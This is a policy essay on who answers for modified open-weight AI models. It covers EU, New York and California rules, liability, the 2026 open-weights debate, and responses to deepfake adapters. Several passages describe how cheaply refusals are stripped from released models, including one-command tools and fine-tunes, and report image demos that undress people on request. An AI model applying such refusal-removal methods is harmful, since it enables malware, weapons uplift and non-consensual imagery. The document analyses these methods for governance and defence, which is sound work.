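Compliance was good at first and then fell. Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, compiled the companies' figures in 2009. Over 90 per cent of growers of borer-resistant corn had planted a large enough refuge between 2003 and 2005, but only 78 per cent did in 2008. A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of the crop, while every farm in the area benefits.

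The corn borer nevertheless stayed susceptible across the Corn Belt for two decades. Another pest, the rootworm, had developed resistance in some Iowa fields by 2009. Missing refuges may have contributed, but farmers had also planted corn with the same trait in those fields for years in a row. That corn never produced enough toxin to kill rootworms with one copy of the resistance gene.

The EPA later approved bags that already contained 5 or 10 per cent ordinary seed, mixed in by the company. A farmer who plants from such a bag can't skip the refuge, so nobody has to check whether farmers planted one.

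### StarLink corn

StarLink was a Bt corn from Aventis. Its protein broke down slowly in digestion, which suggested that it might cause allergies, so in 1998 the EPA approved it only for animal feed and industrial use. Aventis had to get growers to sign agreements to keep the harvest out of human food.

In 2000, farmers planted about 350,000 acres of StarLink, less than half a per cent of the country's corn. That September, a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Many growers later said nobody had told them about the restriction. Others had sold their harvest to grain elevators, which mixed it with ordinary corn. Pollen had also carried the gene into neighbouring fields.

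Food companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis gave up its approval within weeks and paid to divert as much of the crop as it could. In 2003 it and a seed company agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink but were hurt by the collapse in demand. Government scientists tested blood from people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused the reactions. Even so, the Food and Drug Administration didn't withdraw its advice to test corn for StarLink until 2008.

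| | Refuges | StarLink |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yearly survey and farm visits | Signed agreements, but no required tests where farmers sold grain |
| Sanction for a grower | No Bt seed after two bad years | Little beyond a claim for breach of contract |
| Sanction for the company | The EPA could cancel its approval | Lost approval, buy-backs and lawsuits |
| Effect of a few violations | Slightly faster resistance | Contaminated food across the country |

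The last row probably matters most. A refuge rule can succeed with 78 per cent compliance because resistance depends on farmers' average behaviour, whereas a few careless StarLink growers could contaminate grain from hundreds of others. In 2001 the EPA decided to stop approving crops for animal feed only. A rule requiring credit for a model's developer resembles the refuge rule, since most of the benefit survives if some people cheat. A ban on dangerous derivatives is closer to the StarLink case, since a few violations could cause widespread harm.

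### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the main law that divides duties between those who release AI models and those who modify them. Its rules for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) apply only to the "provider". A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A host such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models that others upload.

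Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

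For most language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. If the laboratory trained Alder's 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose Fay trained three times on 5,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each. Processing those 15 million tokens took about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of Alder's total. To become a provider, she would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. That would cost roughly $270,000 to $400,000 on processors like those in the Commission's examples, at two or three dollars an hour each.

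If Fay can't find out or estimate how much computing Alder took, the threshold becomes a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and 10²⁵ for one with **systemic risk**, a category for the most capable models. Alder's threshold would then be 3.3 × 10²² operations, about a seventh of the real one but still far above anything Fay did.

Quinn's rounding and Mara's averaging take almost no computing, but the Commission counts the computing behind all the merged weights when assessing systemic risk. Merging two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the second model's computing would also count as part of the modification. If it did, the person who merged the models would be a provider.

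Dev's student model falls outside these duties more easily. The Commission counts the computing used to generate the teacher's answers (if they aren't public) and to train the student on them, but not the computing used to build the teacher. For a student with 3 billion weights and 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, the total is about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ operations, about 30,000 times as many. If Dev started from another released model, he would count as a modifier of that model, and the one-third test would apply.

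A modifier who crosses the threshold has limited duties. For an ordinary model, these duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document it, respect copyright in the new data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks.

Compute is a reasonable indicator of how much a model has learned, but a bad one of how dangerous it has become. Fay removed Alder's refusals with a millionth of Alder's training compute. The general test, which mentions systemic risk, might still cover a modification that used little compute but made a very capable model dangerous. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines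 aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose judging modifications by changes in behaviour instead, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre.

For models with systemic risk, the original provider seems to remain responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as removing refusals, and allow for them in its risk assessment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

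### What open-source releasers are excused from

Training Alder took more than 10²³ operations but far fewer than 10²⁵, so its laboratory has only the ordinary duties. It can avoid some of these by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence with the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on Alder, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

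The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Apache 2.0 qualifies. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, so Meta's terms for Llama 4 and Moonshot's for Kimi K3 would fail. Kimi K2's licence is harder to judge, because it requires large products to display the model's name and the Commission accepts requirements to give credit.

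The Commission lets releasers keep restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A ban on making sexual images of real people would probably be allowed, but Stable Diffusion's ban on disparaging others might be too broad. Releasers can also make reasonable checks on who downloads the model.

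A releaser can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider and takes on duties for a model it didn't train.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, briefly included a rule on distillation. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a developer had to spend at least $5 million on the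 distillation to be covered.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor had objected that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the bill close to a California transparency law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed both the cost test and the rule on distillation. They also limited large developers to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A distilled model now counts only if it meets the general definition itself, however capable its teacher was.

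California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that dealt with derivatives more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it defined a **covered model derivative** as any of these:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning
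- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this threshold is close to the EU's, which is one-third of the original's training compute. For fine-tuning below the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

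Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that open-weight models could not have satisfied the bill's duties after release, because a releaser can't monitor or update other people's copies. That criticism was fair for early drafts, but the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled, and to take reasonable care rather than guarantee success. Even so, a laboratory that knew a cheap fine-tune would make its model catastrophic could hardly have released the weights, and the bill's supporters wanted that result.

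Newsom objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the thresholds in New York and the EU.

### Derivatives that fall outside every duty

None of the American rules would cover Alder, because training it took only about 1/140 of the computing at which they begin to apply. To see how the rules work, suppose the laboratory also releases Oak, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for more than $100 million, and the four strangers do the same things with Oak as with Alder. The table shows who would have a duty for each derivative.

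| Derivative of Oak | EU AI Act | RAISE, as first signed | RAISE, as amended | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn's quantised copy | Laboratory, through its risk assessment | No separate duty | No separate duty | Laboratory |
| Fay's fine-tune | Laboratory, if the change was foreseeable | No separate duty | No separate duty | Laboratory |
| Mara's merge | Probably the laboratory; Mara's own position is unclear | No separate duty | No separate duty | Probably the laboratory |
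| Dev's distilled model | Nobody, unless the student itself is large enough | Dev, if he spent $5 million | Nobody, unless the student itself is large enough | Nobody, unless the student itself is large enough |

Under the New York law the laboratory has duties for Oak itself, but these don't depend on what Quinn or Fay makes from it.

With Alder, every cell would in effect read "nobody". The laboratory would owe the EU a copyright policy and a data summary, neither of which concerns whether Fay's model refuses to write malware. The Act might not cover Fay even if she trained for months, because it applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and she may be giving hers away as a hobby. A person who fine-tunes a model for private use puts nothing on the market. Such cases are left mostly to laws against particular harmful acts, which apply whichever model someone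 used.

The most significant gap is in the coverage of distilled models. A company could use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a student model on the answers of a much more capable teacher, and the student would fall below all three thresholds. The first version of New York's law would have covered the student if the company had spent enough, though regulators would have had to prove which model was the teacher.

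### Whether releasers should answer for what others make

Duties to test and report are one way to make a releaser responsible. Another is liability, which would let people harmed by Fay's model claim compensation from Alder's laboratory.

The main argument for liability is that the laboratory is the last party able to do much to prevent harm. It can test the model, filter its training data or keep the weights private, but only before it publishes. Fay probably can't pay for serious harm, and her users may be anonymous. A laboratory that never pays for such harm also has little financial reason to prevent it.

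Opponents answer that the laboratory didn't choose the harm, since Fay decided to remove the refusals and somebody else decided to use the result. Courts are often reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool for a stranger's crime, though less so if the crime was foreseeable. Casper and colleagues add that open models tend to be modified in many stages, often in several countries, so it is hard to decide who is accountable. If Mara's merge causes harm, an expert may not be able to tell which parent contributed the dangerous ability. Strict liability would also fall most heavily on open releases, since a company with a closed model can at least close a user's account.

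The StarLink lawsuits give some support to the first side. In 2002 a federal judge let farmers whose corn had been contaminated sue Aventis for negligence and nuisance, although they had never dealt with the company. But StarLink spread through pollen and ordinary grain handling, whereas Alder's refusals disappear only when somebody removes them. Aventis had also failed to meet conditions that the EPA had set to guard against this contamination.

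The best compromise is probably to judge the releaser by what it knew or should have known when it published the model. Removing refusals is cheap and common, so a laboratory that relied on them alone to contain a dangerous ability would have been careless. If Fay added dangerous knowledge that the model had never had, she should be responsible. Courts would need to compare the model before and after her changes, which is possible when both files are available.

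The EU's new product liability directive can cover some derivatives. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold Fay's model could therefore be liable, but Fay might not be if she gave it away.

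### The 2026 argument over restricting open weights

In July 2026 the question became whether the United States should restrict open-weight models at all. More than 270 technology companies and other organisations eventually signed Microsoft's open letter responding to the proposed ban on Chinese models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

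The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outsiders find flaws. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they propose no duty for those who make or release them. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but for published weights it would mean acting after the harm, when copies are already in circulation.

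Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would achieve little, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

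Amodei disagreed with the signatories about defence. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories argue largely from software, where a defender can fix a flaw within days. Neither side has direct evidence about biology, and Amodei wanted tests to settle the matter.

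Critics suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that mainly protect the largest companies. Techdirt (2026) argued that tests would find dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation would not improve safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors. It also predicted that compulsory testing would become paperwork that only big companies could afford.

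Techdirt is right about misuse, but Amodei justified the action on distillation mainly by the risk that authoritarian governments would catch up with the United States, and safety tests wouldn't address that risk. The worry about paperwork is reasonable too. The industry proposals that Amodei praised would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so the extent to which the proposals protect large companies would depend on the capability threshold.

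The Next Web called Anthropic inconsistent. In June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's own newest models, and the company protested that other models already had the ability that worried officials. The open letter's supporters could make the same point about restricting open weights. But the episode also supports Amodei's position, because the order took the models offline for nearly three weeks, and no government could take published weights offline.

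Amodei's tests would happen before release, and he doesn't explain who would test a derivative. Requiring every fine-tuner to do it would be unworkable because so many derivatives appear each day. But if the law required testers to fine-tune a model before judging it, the releaser would be responsible for the changes that people predictably make, much as a seed company that mixes refuge seed into the bag no longer depends on the farmer to plant it separately.

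## Responding to a harmful derivative

Testing a model before release makes harmful derivatives less likely, but some will still appear. Suppose again that Alder generates images. An anonymous user trains an adapter for it on 20 photographs of a woman called Nora and uploads the file to a host. Quinn then adds the adapter to a website that sells fake nude pictures. The laboratory has little power over Quinn, who never accepted Alder's licence, but Nora, the host and a prosecutor have other options.

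### How many such models exist

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on the hosting site Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters like the one of Nora, which take about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good graphics card to make. The tag could be misleading, since one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 15,349 image models from Civitai and Hugging Face, the Oxford researchers read the names and descriptions and judged that about 2,080 were intended to depict real people, and 96 per cent of those people were women.

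The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study can't show how many models people used to make sexual pictures. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy" and 0.2 per cent the tag "nude", but Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those words. The count also excludes anything shared privately.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar figure for the same site. They classed about 15 per cent of its 221,304 adapters, or roughly 33,000, as made to reproduce particular people.

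Some users paid for such models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests on Civitai that offered a reward, and confirmed by hand that 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Only 24 of those had sample images that Civitai rated as adult. That number is probably too low, because the language model used to find deepfakes rejected explicit images and relied on the text of those requests instead.

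10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original language models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and used keywords and the accounts of known producers. GPT-5 then sorted the results, and no human checked its accuracy. The count excludes other hosts, and it includes some duplicates because it is based on pages rather than distinct sets of weights.

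Production of models with their refusals removed rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after a tool called Heretic reduced the process to a single command in November 2025. Many people want these models for fiction or security research, so the total is not a count of harmful models. The researchers also found 1,643 programs on GitHub built around such models and classed 25 per cent of the programs as explicitly malicious.

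### Evidence and the first report

Nora should save the evidence before she reports the adapter, because the uploader may rename or delete it. She needs the page's address, the uploader's name, the date, any sample images and the file's **hash**, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, so a renamed copy has the same hash. If the person depicted were a child, Nora should not download anything or test the model, since possessing the resulting images is a crime in many countries. She should go to the police or to a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

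Her first report goes to the host. Hugging Face bans sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people shown. It is less clear whether Hugging Face also bans models that can produce such content. Hawkins and colleagues read a ban on content published without consent as covering every model of an identifiable person. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids such models. Civitai's rules at the time of the Oxford study had a similar gap, because they covered the pictures on a model's page but not what the model could make after someone downloaded it.

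Hugging Face lets people report models, but victims may not find the process easy to use. In July 2026, US Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) asked the company to explain how people can report that a hosted tool was used to make intimate images of them.

The response can also be slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the 5,000 models were still online more than a week after 404 Media reported on them. Hugging Face later removed some tools that journalists had found. But in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen adapters that one user had uploaded for making fake nudes of politicians and commentators. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts.

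Altered language models get similar treatment. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July, and that it removed one marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up.

The US **Take It Down Act** gives Nora a deadline for getting pictures removed. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers real and AI-generated images, but an adapter is not an image, so the host might have to delete the samples on the page within 48 hours and could leave up the adapter that made them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, but sets no fixed deadline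 for removing it.

The laboratory can report the adapter too, but its copyright claim is weak because the adapter contains none of Alder's numbers. If the uploader posted selfies that Nora took, she has a much stronger claim to those photographs. The laboratory has more influence over a company that openly runs its models. In July 2025 Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of Stable Diffusion, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would stop offering image generation with the company's main models on its servers. The change did not affect copies on people's own computers.

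### Searching for copies

Removing one model's page may leave many copies of the model online. 10a Labs found that altered language models averaged 2.4 compressed copies each, mostly from accounts other than the maker's. Three accounts had produced 52 per cent of these copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A host could reduce the supply faster by dealing with such accounts than by pursuing more than 1,000 makers, although two of the three also repackage many ordinary models.

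There are also places to look besides Hugging Face. Of the GitHub programs, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a service for downloading and running models, while 14 per cent pointed to a direct download from Hugging Face.

Hashes work well for finding exact copies. The 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face had been re-uploaded by users after Civitai banned them, under names such as "Test model". A separate website matched each model's original name or hash to its new address. The reporter found the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of the deleted models and their hashes. Hugging Face could also find copies this way, and could block known files at upload. But changing a single weight produces a new hash, so the host would need to compare weights to catch an edited copy.

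Even if every copy disappeared, somebody with one photograph of Nora could still make such images with an ordinary image editor. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) prompted the models behind the top nine image-editing demos on Hugging Face to undress an AI-generated person. Seven did so after one plain request. The researchers also used a language model to review the code of the site's most popular image and video demos, and found a check on the output in only 3 per cent.

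To see what users ask for, the researchers put up image-editing demos that returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. In 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, the target was a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved recognisable people, so a filter for famous names would miss nearly all of them.

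The findings are good evidence that removing custom adapters won't be enough, even though the sample is small, a model did most of the sorting, and nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype from August that automatically tests demos for this ability, so a host wouldn't have to wait for victims to complain.

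### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai acted fastest when it was about to lose its income. On 22 May 2025 it banned every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said the ban was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners and had to be finished that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. According to LA Weekly, Civitai's card processor was to stop serving the company on 23 May because the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content.

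The site then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. This is more than the Oxford count, but uploads had reached almost 2,400 a month by December 2024, so five more months of growth would explain most of the difference.

The 5,000 models that moved to Hugging Face are about a tenth of those deleted, and others may be hidden elsewhere. Many users went to a rival site, Tensor.Art, until it too restricted celebrity and pornographic models under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people learning to make the images privately as the legal risks of sharing them grew.

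The ban probably reduced casual use. Someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name won't find a file called "Test model" unless they already know about the separate index. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper the trade "at least temporarily", which seems about right.

Relying on payment companies to make the rules is crude, though. They don't have to justify their decisions to a court, and Civitai's ban also covered fan art of Indiana Jones and models that people might use to mock Vladimir Putin. Payment companies also have little power over a site that takes no card payments.

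### Action against the maker and the website

The person who uploaded Nora's adapter is hard to identify, and a host may know only an email address and a network address. A prosecutor can demand those records but must also show that the uploader committed a crime. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake of an identifiable person without consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. The law covers the sample images, and Quinn's customers if they post what they buy. It doesn't cover the adapter itself or a picture that someone makes but doesn't publish.

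In Britain, prosecutors can act earlier, before anyone publishes a picture. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This matters because, as Casper and colleagues note, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the UK had also passed a ban on distributing the equivalent tools for pictures of adults, but had not yet brought it into force.

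Quinn's website is an easier target because it needs customers, a domain name and a way to take payment. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek court orders and civil penalties against businesses that break other laws. As Henderson and Lemley note, the complaint described how the sites used modified open-source models, but the city didn't need any model's licence or its developer's help.

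By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. That took most of a year, and anyone who wanted to start another site could still get the underlying models.

The EU's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it covers AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The second category matters for general image editors, whose makers can say they never designed them for this. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Quinn's website is plainly an AI system. It is less clear that an adapter is one, since it can't run alone, and regulators have had only days to apply the rule.

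| Response | How fast it worked | What it leaves in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the host | Sometimes more than a week for models; 48 hours under US law for images | Downloaded copies and copies on other sites |
| Search by hash | Minutes, once somebody has the list | Any copy with even a small change |
| Pressure from payment companies | Days | Re-uploads, private copies and sites that don't need card payments |
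| New terms from the releaser | Immediate for a company that complies | Everything people run themselves |
| Public lawsuit against websites | About ten months to close ten sites | The models, and any new sites built on them |

For Nora, the first two steps are worth taking at once, but the website does the most visible damage and takes the longest to shut down. She can also complain to its payment company and web host without waiting for a court to act.

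### Recalling seed from the field

Seed companies have sometimes had to recall seed after farmers planted it. In the winter of 2018–19, Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, found traces of a genetically modified rapeseed in ordinary seed it had sold in France and Germany. The EU had not approved the modified plant for cultivation. The traces made up less than 0.005 per cent of the seed, but farmers dug up about 8,000 hectares in France and up to 3,000 in Germany. Bayer offered them €2,000 per hectare, roughly €20 million in all. The farmers also agreed not to grow rapeseed there the next season, in case stray seeds sprouted.

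Bayer could do this because it knew which batches were involved and could find the buyers, and because a crop stays in place for months. It also caught the problem before grain from different farms was mixed at harvest. The StarLink recall began after harvest and was much less complete.

For a few hours after an upload, a host is in something like Bayer's position, because it controls the only public copy and may know which accounts downloaded it. After that, the model is harder to withdraw than StarLink was, because a downloader can keep a copy for years without using it and then make it widely available again in an afternoon. Even if downloaders were paid to destroy their copies, nobody could be sure that they had.

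### When removal comes too late

For sexual images, partial removal still helps, because each person who gives up looking means fewer pictures. The same is not true of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose one downloader in a million would use it successfully for an attack, and that downloaders act independently. The chance of at least one attack after *N* downloads is

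1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

If a host removes the model after 2,000 downloads, the chance is 0.2 per cent. It rises to 63 per cent after 1 million downloads and 95 per cent after 3 million, which is about a month's downloads for gpt-oss. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the real one could be far lower, but the pattern would be similar. Removing a model promptly helps a great deal if nobody re-uploads the file, but removal hardly helps once the model is popular.

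A harmful derivative's download count usually matters less than its parent's. If somebody turns Alder into a dangerous model with $100 of fine-tuning, others can do the same with the millions of copies of Alder that remain after that model is removed.

A laboratory that discovers this after release should still act. It can stop distributing Alder, ask hosts to do the same, and tell governments and the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their customers more carefully. It should do so privately at first. A public warning that names the file and the method would tell attackers what to download while it was still available. (Bouchaud and Semenzin faced a milder form of this problem and told Hugging Face about their findings before publishing them.)

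None of these steps retrieves a copy, so the most important decision is whether to publish the weights at all. Releasing them and watching for misuse makes sense when a later version can fix the fault. If a model fails its biology safety tests, the first sign of misuse might be an outbreak, so the laboratory should keep the weights on its own servers or retrain the model without the dangerous data.
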